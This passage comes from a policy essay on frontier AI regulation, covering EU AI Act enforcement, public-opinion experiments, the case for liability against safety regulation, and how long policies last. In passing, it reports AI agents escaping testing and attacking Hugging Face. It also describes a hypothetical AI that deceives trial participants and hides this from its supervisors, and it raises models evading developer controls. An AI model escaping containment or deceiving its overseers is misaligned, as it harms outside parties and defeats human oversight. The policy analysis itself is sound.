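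The text therefore probably covers an internal model that helps to serve Europeans, but probably not one that an American developer uses only for its own research. A developer that has signed the code has also promised to assess risks during development, but the Commission would have difficulty enforcing that promise for a model that never falls within the Act.

### The first investigations

The AI Office gained its main enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission had already been using informal contacts, and by July 31 it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI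 agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face from a company blog post.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

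In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the investigation's requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

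By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it had only sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies. It has not announced a fine or a finding that either company broke the Act.

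The exclusion for testing is the companies' best defence. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not police the testing itself, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

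Scannell has the better reading of Article 2(8), which excludes activities according to when they take place and does not mention their effects. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these companies meant to keep their agents inside. The Commission has a safer argument if a company later sold the same model in Europe. The company's risk assessment for that model should have dealt with an escape during development, and the AI Office could penalize a poor assessment without claiming that the test was a sale.

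Measured against the five-step ranking of frontier provisions, the Act has requirements in force for safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Outside evaluation, which comes close to the fourth step, is compulsory only for developers that follow the code. The power to restrict or withdraw a model belongs on the top step, but nobody needs the Commission's permission to release one, so the AI Office would usually have to find the problem and then step in.

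### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is also based on Article 114. Some of the dates below come from 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese account of the start of enforcement.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
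| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

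The duties most like those for toys and machines were the ones delayed. In its recitals, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise conformity assessments. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point for market surveillance, 高 reports. The frontier duties were less exposed to these problems because they relied on a code of practice and a single office in Brussels.

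EU legislators added the new ban to a law whose main purpose was to reduce the burden on companies, which shows how much easier it was to agree on protecting children and victims of sexual abuse. The ban covers systems designed to produce the prohibited material, and general systems that foreseeably produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Like American chatbot laws, it does not address catastrophic risk, but the Act already contained duties for frontier models, and nobody had to give those up to get the ban.

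### Does product law suit frontier models?

Developers keep changing a frontier model after release, and customers find uses that nobody tested, whereas a saw is finished when it leaves the factory and its maker knows roughly what people will do with it. Some of the worst dangers from a model arise before there is anything to sell, and the victims may be people who never bought or used it. Bertuzzi points out that officials have to regulate a fast-changing technology without a scientific consensus on how to prevent large-scale harm. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for continual experiment and argues that this makes the rules less stable.

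Product law also leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties for frontier models depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for instance, how much computation a company used and what its tests found, which would take more staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The EU also spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, before getting any. American officials had been testing Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement since 2024, so a legal duty does not guarantee better information than a voluntary arrangement.

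Because the law is so broad, regulators also have to choose which risks to focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its effort on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped the AI Office would not waste its energy on "niche concerns" and would work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, feared the US government would treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had with the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

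Defenders of the Act can answer that the alternative was probably weaker law or none. Article 114 gave the EU an undisputed power to act, and companies that want European customers have to accept the conditions. Product law also makes checks before sale seem normal, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission usually has to wait for a false claim or a likely injury. Both approaches protect people as buyers, but only the European one led to a duty to check a model for loss-of-control risks before it has hurt anyone.

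The AI Act also created lasting duties for developers sooner than American rules did. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect. Biden's reporting requirement came earlier, but Trump revoked it before Article 55 applied.

The Act's recitals name loss of control and help with weapons among the systemic risks, so legislators argued openly from catastrophic risk as well as product safety. Product law supplied the treaty power and the practice of checking products before sale, and ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it gave legislators a reason to apply both to frontier models.

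## What surveys and experiments show about the frames

Advocates of almost any AI rule can cite a poll in which most people agree with them. Such polls measure support, the share of people who say they favour a rule. Support is different from salience, which is how much people care about a subject compared with others, and from persuasion, which is whether an argument changes anyone's mind. A voter can want safety tests for AI, ignore the subject when voting, and hold the same view whether an advocate talks about children or China. To measure persuasion properly, researchers must give different arguments to randomly assigned groups and compare the results, and few have done this for AI.

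### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give some of the best evidence on public support for regulating AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

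The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

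People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times as large as the preference for governments over firms, or for international over national rules. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, which narrowed the overall gap. Where the aims differed, the figures imply that about 60 percent of people chose safety.

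The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.072). The preference hardly varied between workplaces, policing and warfare, even though the survey mentioned battlefield advantage in the warfare case. One might have expected more people to favour innovation there if the argument about competition with China strongly influenced the public.

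The proposals did not mention frontier models, audits or children, and all participants read the same balanced introductions. The experiment therefore shows what people want from AI rules in general, but not which argument would persuade them to support a particular bill.

### Distrust of technology firms

Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as risky and among those who knew more about it. It did not differ significantly by political ideology or by trust in technology firms. On the seven-point scale, people with high trust in the firms scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust (95 percent confidence interval about -0.02 to 0.29). When Lundgren and Tallberg counted only whether people agreed that AI needs regulation, the high-trust group had about 30 percent higher odds of agreeing, a statistically significant difference.

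This is awkward for the populist frame, which relies on hostility to the companies. If distrust were the main reason people wanted AI rules, respondents who trusted the companies should have been less supportive, but they were not. Advocates who attack the companies may therefore be appealing to people who already agree with them, while putting off supporters of regulation who admire the companies. However, high-trust respondents had a weaker preference for government authority over self-regulation. Distrust may be more useful for arguing that companies should not regulate themselves than for arguing that AI needs rules at all.

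In an earlier American survey, by contrast, people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*; 1,099 respondents in 2023). However, those restrictions were slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, which are much tougher measures than "regulation". Someone can trust OpenAI, agree that it needs rules, and still oppose a ban. The populist frame might therefore do more to build support for the strongest frontier provisions, although neither survey tested whether criticising the companies changes anyone's view.

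### Polls that set children against industry

The best-known American figure comes from a 2025 poll of 2,000 voters by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov. The pollsters asked whether Congress should put first "preventing states from passing their own AI laws" or "passing guardrails to protect children from AI-related harms". They told voters that state laws could burden technology companies and slow the industry's growth, and gave addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide as examples of the harms to children. Ninety percent chose the guardrails, including 89 percent of Trump voters and 95 percent of Harris voters, according to the pollsters' article in Deseret News (2025).

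The question tied industry growth to blocking state laws and set it against three of the worst things that can happen to a child, though advocates often summarise the result as 90 percent preferring child safety to industry growth. Voters did not have to accept any burden themselves, such as proving their age to use a chatbot. The result shows that a politician would be unwise to side publicly with the industry over children, but it is weak evidence of how many voters would support a particular law.

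The British figure of 78 percent comes from *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks*, a January 2025 release by the children's charity NSPCC. The polling company Savanta surveyed 3,356 people for the charity, according to First Response Training's *Calls for child safety checks on generative AI products*. The 78 percent wanted new generative AI tools checked for child safety, even if people had to wait longer for them. This is closer to a frontier provision, since it concerns checks before release and mentions the longer wait, although the checks would cover only dangers to children.

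Other polls help to show how much the mention of children adds.

| Poll | Protective option | Competing aim or cost | Share choosing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, US | Guardrails for children | Blocking state laws that could slow industry growth | 90% |
| Common Sense Media, US | Protecting kids and teens from dangers online | Generally avoiding regulation, for growth and innovation | 86% (7% chose the alternative) |
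| Fox News, US | Protecting public interests | Promoting innovation | 80% (19% chose the alternative) |
| NSPCC, UK | Child safety checks on new products | Delayed releases | 78% |
| Demand Progress, US | More government oversight of AI companies | Slower AI progress | 57% |

A Fox News poll got 80 percent without mentioning children, so most of the 86 percent in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* would probably have chosen protection anyway. The lowest figure in the table is from *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a release by the advocacy group Demand Progress. In the same poll, 79 percent wanted companies to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. Support for strict rules seems to fall when people have to consider slower progress, but not below half.

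The Institute for Family Studies had also polled 763 voters in June 2025 about the moratorium on state AI laws. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports a large majority against it, though much smaller than the 9-to-1 majority for guardrails. The two questions differed in several ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of mentioning children. A pollster could measure that effect by asking half the sample a question about "children" and the other half the same question with the word "people" instead.

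### Experiments on the arguments themselves

No known randomised experiment compares all five kinds of message about AI: child safety, national security, consumer protection, populist and direct-risk. The nearest is a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The trial had no separate message about children.

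The direct-risk frame scored low for mobilising people, but experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did not support the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. Among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, messages about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

The clearest randomised test of security language is in Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a report on a survey of 2,774 British adults. The researchers split their sample into three groups and asked how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI capabilities. One group got only that question, another got it with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the third got it with "before China does" added.

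In the neutral group, 53 percent answered "extremely" or "very" important. Mentioning the United States raised this share by 10 points, and mentioning China raised it by 2. With about 900 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 4 to 5 points, so the effect of mentioning China could easily be zero. Mentioning China also made opinion more extreme, as both "extremely important" and "not very important at all" became more common. Diffusion reports much larger effects among supporters of particular parties, such as an 8-point fall among Green voters when China was mentioned, but some of these groups were probably too small to give reliable figures.

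The question was about building AI, not restricting it. Even where mentioning a rival had an effect, it increased support for having a national AI industry, which a government could use as a reason for lighter rules.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared more themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, but did not assign each person to just one. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn at random from 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, the theme closest to the populist frame, did poorly, and existential risk did worst.

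This method produces a clear ranking, but because people must reject one message in every set, it cannot show whether the losing message would have worked alone. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single wording could affect the result. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the whole mental health theme's score. The focus groups gave reason for caution about the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but usually thought it was up to them to retrain, so the worry seldom led them to politics.

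Diffusion also played recorded messages to its respondents, who rated the persuasiveness of each from 0 to 100. After people had time to think, the average rating was 70.4 for a message about long-term risks from AI, 72.7 for one about an independent regulator, and 75.4 for one about artists' copyright. These differences are small, and the ratings don't measure whether people changed their opinions. During the regulator message, ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in every group of voters as the speaker proposed a body that could "test, audit, and switch off unsafe systems". A specific remedy may persuade people more than another description of the danger.

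In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found that participants in American focus groups of conservatives and liberals supported six specific measures, including government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea.

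Persuading people that a catastrophe was plausible was harder. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, it described present harms, including harm to children, then the escape of OpenAI's agent and its attack on Hugging Face, and finally future dangers. Participants found those dangers much more believable than in July. Engagious plausibly credits the real incident, but the firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random. The result still suggests that a script can persuade people by starting with child safety and then using a real incident to introduce direct risk.

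None of these tests included a message about companies deceiving or injuring buyers, so there is hardly any evidence on how well the consumer-protection frame persuades people.

### Why Congress can ignore a large majority

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When voters pay little attention to an issue, organised interests and officials have more influence over it. Concern has grown since then. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a clear increase from a year earlier. But hardly anyone named AI as the reason for their vote in November 2026.

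A senator who blocks a frontier bill therefore risks little with most of the voters who support it, while one who sponsors it may face millions of dollars of hostile advertising. Legislators may also hear less support for safety from the people around them than from voters in general. In the seven-country study, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation by 8.5 points less than respondents with none of these.

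Child safety's greatest advantage is probably that it attracts public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no public searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. The expert statement on extinction and the summit at Bletchley Park had little visible effect on searches. But a law that covers only children can satisfy people who became interested for this reason.

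Even for children's laws, broad support for action in polls does not show which bill Congress should pass. National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) reported that eight in ten parents wanted Congress to pass meaningful protections. The group used this result to oppose the KIDS Act, which it said would weaken stronger state laws. The House passed its child safety package that summer anyway, and the package's supporters could have claimed that it gave those same parents what they wanted.

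Passing a weak law could also reduce demand for a stronger one. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reports a 2023 German survey of 1,506 people in which support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether respondents thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. This is only a correlation, but it gives opponents of strict rules a reason to offer modest ones.

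Incidents can make an issue more salient only if people hear about them. Most participants in the Engagious groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before the researchers described it, and many were horrified when they learned of it.

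## Why rules about harm fit poorly with checks before release

The suicides that drew public attention to AI regulation also shaped the laws that followed. Adam Raine's parents, for example, could name the product he had used and quote what it wrote to him. Rules for frontier models, by contrast, mostly concern events that are rare or have never happened. Most of the victims would never have used the model, which might not be on sale.

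Child safety laws and frontier laws differ in which harms they cover, as well as in whether they act before or after an injury. Adam's Law makes companies assess a companion chatbot's risks before release, but it covers only harms "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot". A company can therefore complete the assessment without considering what an adult terrorist could do with the underlying model, or what the model might do by itself.

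### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) gives economists' standard account of when the law should wait for harm and when it should step in earlier. Shavell compares liability, which makes injurers pay their victims afterwards, with safety regulation, which sets requirements in advance, and identifies four factors for choosing between them.

1. Who knows the risk. If companies understand their risks better than officials do, it makes sense to threaten them with damages and let them choose the precautions. If officials know more, they should set the rules. Frontier developers know their own models best, but governments hold much of the secret knowledge about weapons, so this factor is inconclusive. Liability also relies on what victims notice, as Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out. A parent can often read the conversations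 that preceded a child's injury, but people outside a laboratory rarely see a model nearly escape from it.

2. Whether the injurer can pay. A large AI company can pay damages for a death. It could not pay for a pandemic.

3. Whether the injurer would face a lawsuit. A terrorist who got help from a chatbot may never admit it, and may have used textbooks as well. The usual correction is to raise the damages, so that a company that victims can successfully sue one time in ten pays ten times the harm. This does not work if the company cannot pay for the harm even once.

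4. Administrative cost. Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, while regulation costs money all the time. Lawsuits are expensive when they do happen, at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, by the estimates Shavell cites. Frontier rules cover only a few developers, which keeps the cost of regulating them down. Rules for every chatbot that a child might use cover many more companies.

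Shavell concluded that liability should be the main way to control ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct limits. A chatbot's injury to a child is closer to an ordinary accident, while the risk that a model could help cause a pandemic is closer to a serious hazard. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, because regulators lack perfect information and some injurers escape a lawsuit or cannot pay in full.

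Adam's Law requires an assessment before release and also lets an injured child sue. By contrast, only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's frontier act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Customers also put pressure on companies without going to court, by paying less for products they know are dangerous or no longer buying them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that this pressure helps to control product accidents but does much less about catastrophes whose victims are not customers. Parents who learn that a chatbot is unsafe can cancel their subscription, but people who catch an engineered disease may never have been customers of the company responsible.

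### The numbers for a company that cannot pay

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm.

- Expected harm is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year.
- The developer's expected payment is at most 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year.

The developer therefore faces at most five cents of liability for every dollar of expected harm, and would face less if it had a chance of winning in court.

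Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk at a cost of $10 billion a year. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the developer at most $2.5 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. Another safeguard might leave the chance of an accident unchanged but reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. That would save the developer nothing, because damage of either size would bankrupt it.

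This is the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a careful injurer owes nothing, than under strict liability. If the safeguard that halves the risk cost $4 billion, the developer would still reject it under strict liability, because it would save only $2.5 billion. Under negligence, the safeguard might count as reasonable care. The developer would then buy it, because it would remove the whole $5 billion of expected liability. The developer would reject the $10 billion version under either rule.

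The developer would also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full coverage would be $100 billion a year, and $95 billion of that would pay for losses the developer would never have to bear. Even if the developer wanted full coverage, no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

The example leaves out motives other than money. Some founders may be more careful than it implies because they do not want to kill anyone. But Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also sees pressures toward less care, including overconfidence and a race for market share.

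Regulation avoids the judgment-proof problem because officials can penalize a company for skipping a precaution, whether or not anyone is hurt. The penalty has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule, but it does not have to match the harm. If skipping an audit saved a developer $20 million, Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million would not be enough by itself.

### Weil's punitive damages

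Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe but thinks courts can solve the problem. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, or smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. While it still had the money, the company would pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

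In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

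Weil admits that current law makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove. Courts also dislike punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and in his example they are 200 times larger. He thinks state courts could change these doctrines, though legislation would be faster and would let companies know the rules in advance.

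The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have better information than a regulator had before release, because the jury would know how the system had failed. This is a good answer to people who want regulators to weigh costs against benefits, but it is less convincing against a simple duty to run a test, which officials can impose without assigning a monetary value to extinction.

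His proposal also depends on near misses happening. Suppose the $500 billion developer has a 10 percent chance each year of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. Punitive damages of $100 billion would add only $10 billion to its expected payments, far less than the $100 billion of expected harm. To match that harm, the court would have to award $1 trillion, twice what the company is worth. Weil concedes that his approach works badly if such near misses are unlikely, although he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

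Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. A developer that trained its chatbot to stop encouraging self-harm would have done little to reduce the risk from pathogens. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger and said that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small accident is connected to the large risk. By that standard, suicides linked to chatbots would rarely justify punitive damages for catastrophic risk. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 fit better, but no court is publicly known to have awarded such damages for them.

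Weil would add compulsory insurance, with coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless it found an insurer or raised enough money to cover itself. He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. In effect, an insurer would check the model before release instead of an official. Trout favours a narrower requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together.

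### Testing a chatbot and testing a frontier model

| | Harmful conversations with a child | Help with weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators measure | How often the chatbot encourages self-harm or keeps a child from seeking help | Whether people get further with the model than without it | Whether the model can evade its developer's controls, and whether it tries to |
| Who can judge the results | Child psychologists and crisis counsellors | Biologists, chemists and nuclear experts, some with access to secrets | Specialists in AI agents and computer security |
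| What they test | The finished product, with its filters and age settings | The model with and without its safeguards, which a thief could remove | The model acting as an agent, with access to tools and computers |
| When they need the results | Before release | Before release, and early enough to protect the model from theft | During development, before wide internal use |

The tests do overlap on manipulation, which Europe's code of practice already covers. A chatbot that flatters a teenager into depending on it may do the same to an adult, and Sonia Livingstone told Transformer that adults are "equally vulnerable" to manipulation. But a chatbot that is kind and honest with children could still give an expert useful advice on growing a virus.

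Audits of chatbots and frontier models have more in common than the tests do. Under Adam's Law, independent auditors check whether a company has the policies and internal controls that the law requires and has followed them. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. Illinois's frontier auditors will also check compliance, as Levi and colleagues explain. Both jobs require auditors to trace which version of a model a company released, compare the company's records with its promises, and stay independent of the client that pays them. California's chatbot duties begin in July 2027, six months before Illinois's audit requirement, so some firms may have relevant experience by then.

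Suppose an auditor examines a company whose chatbot runs on a frontier model. The company has evaluated the chatbot for each harm to children that Adam's Law covers, listed the benchmarks it used and documented its safeguards, but it has never tested whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can truthfully report that the company has complied. The law lets companies reuse an assessment from another law only if its scope and effect are substantially similar, so this provision gives the company no incentive to combine child safety and biological weapons in one assessment.

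Requiring audits of chatbots can therefore train auditors and get companies used to outside scrutiny, but the audits cannot provide evidence about weapons or loss of control unless legislators require them to cover those subjects.

### Provisions that serve both purposes

Published plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent auditors can help with both child safety and catastrophic risk. They help less with catastrophic risk if the law limits them to harms to minors or to products already released.

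| Provision | Limited to harms to minors | Limited to released products |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan | Describes protections for children but not controls on weapons help | Leaves out models that the developer uses only internally |
| Incident reports | Cover injured children but not stolen models or cyberattacks | Leave out escapes during testing |
| Whistleblower protection | Does not protect an employee who reports a weapons risk | Does not protect an employee who reports a danger in an unreleased model |
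| Independent auditors | Gain experience but do not examine catastrophic risk | Examine catastrophic risk only in the models on sale |

A published plan loses most of its value for frontier safety if it covers only risks to minors. It is still worth having if it covers all serious risks but only for released models. MeriTalk reports that Illinois, like California, requires developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The public can learn something about the released model from such a summary, though it may come too late to prevent the model's theft or escape.

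Limiting a law to released products weakens incident reporting most. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing and gave the public its clearest evidence that AI agents could get out of hand. A law that covered only products on sale would not have required companies to report them, and the same issue is already in dispute under the European Union's AI Act. A law that covered only harm to minors would have excluded them too. Adam's Law requires companies to let outsiders report child safety incidents, but those reports go to the companies themselves.

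Whistleblower protection is the easiest to write broadly. A legislature can protect employees who report any serious danger to the public without deciding whether the danger comes from a chatbot or a pathogen. A law that covers only released products loses much of its purpose, because employees are often the only people who know how an unreleased model behaves. In Illinois, the whistleblower duties begin a year before developers must have a safety plan or an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). During that year, employees may be one of the state's best sources of information about unreleased models.

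Independent auditors still have some value when a law is limited to minors, because the auditing firms gain staff and experience. But other auditors may learn little from their findings, since Adam's Law keeps reports to the attorney general confidential. The redacted audits that Illinois developers must publish would at least let outsiders compare how different auditors work.

Limiting rules to minors also gives developers a way to avoid them. Most of Adam's Law, including the risk assessment, applies only to companies that allow children to use their chatbots. A developer could ban minors, check its users' ages and skip the assessment, while still selling the same model to adults. The law also exempts chatbots that a company offers only to its own staff. Both exemptions are reasonable for child safety, but for frontier safety they could leave out a developer's most capable model while the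 developer is using it to help build the next one.

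## Which policies survive a change of government

A later government can repeal a legal duty, or keep it on the books and stop enforcing it. Biden's reporting requirement for frontier AI developers, which was justified on national security grounds, ended the day he left office. He had imposed it by executive order, which a successor can easily revoke whatever the argument behind it, so this case alone doesn't show that national security arguments produce fragile policy. Testing that requires comparing policies that rest on the same argument but take different legal forms, and policies that take the same legal form but rest on different arguments.

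### What it takes to undo a policy

An executive order is the easiest policy to undo. A president can generally revoke or change any earlier order without anyone else's consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. Even so, presidents left alone about three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 orders their predecessors issued between 1937 and January 2021. Orders that moved, released or set aside government property or staff lasted more often than others, because a new order cannot bring back land that the government has sold. Biden's reporting duty had no such protection, since it worked only as long as companies kept sending reports.

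Repealing an agency's rule takes longer. Officials generally have to repeat the process used to make it, according to the *EELP Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), a guide from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy programme (EELP). They publish a proposal, take comments, explain their decision and then often defend it in court. An agency can skip the comments if it has "good cause", but EELP's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that courts treat this exception as "essentially an emergency procedure". Congress can also overturn a rule by statute, sometimes with a fast-track vote, or forbid the agency to spend money on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*.

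Export controls are a large exception. The U.S. Code exempts them from the usual rulemaking procedures and from most court review. Officials can therefore act quickly against a foreign buyer, and their successors can change the controls just as quickly.

An enforcement policy is even easier to abandon, because officials can stop bringing cases, and courts seldom review a decision not to act. Officials can weaken a rule or statute in the same way, without changing its text.

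A bill to repeal a federal statute faces the same filibuster and veto as any other bill. Undoing a state law takes less support, because the state's own legislature can repeal it and Congress can preempt it.

An EU regulation requires the most people to agree before it can be changed, so no single election could secure a change. The Commission has to propose it, and then both the Parliament and the Council of national ministers have to approve it. In the Council, that normally takes 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

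### Research on why laws last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied six American reforms that Congress and officials had adopted for the general public, without much help from powerful interest groups and often against their opposition. He told the Niskanen Center that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted". Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, summarizes the book's main finding that such reforms last best if they change institutions or how policy gets made. Airline deregulation is the usual example of success. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and new airlines built their businesses on the new rules. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special breaks but left Congress free to add new ones, which it did.

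Rules for frontier AI closely resemble his cases, since everyone would benefit a little from avoiding a catastrophe while a few rich companies bear the cost. On his account, a duty to be audited should last longer than a duty to publish a plan, because it creates firms that depend on audits for income and will lobby to keep them. I am extrapolating from six cases on other subjects, though, and a duty that costs companies more also gives them more reason to fight it.

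Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how soon Congress changes its significant laws. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) found that laws from diverse coalitions are less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. Their later project report, which Grantome reproduces, adds that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government. This is a warning for any frontier bill in 2027, when a Democratic Congress will need a Republican president's signature. But Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, so a modest frontier law that Congress toughened two years later would look short-lived in their data, even though its supporters would welcome the change.

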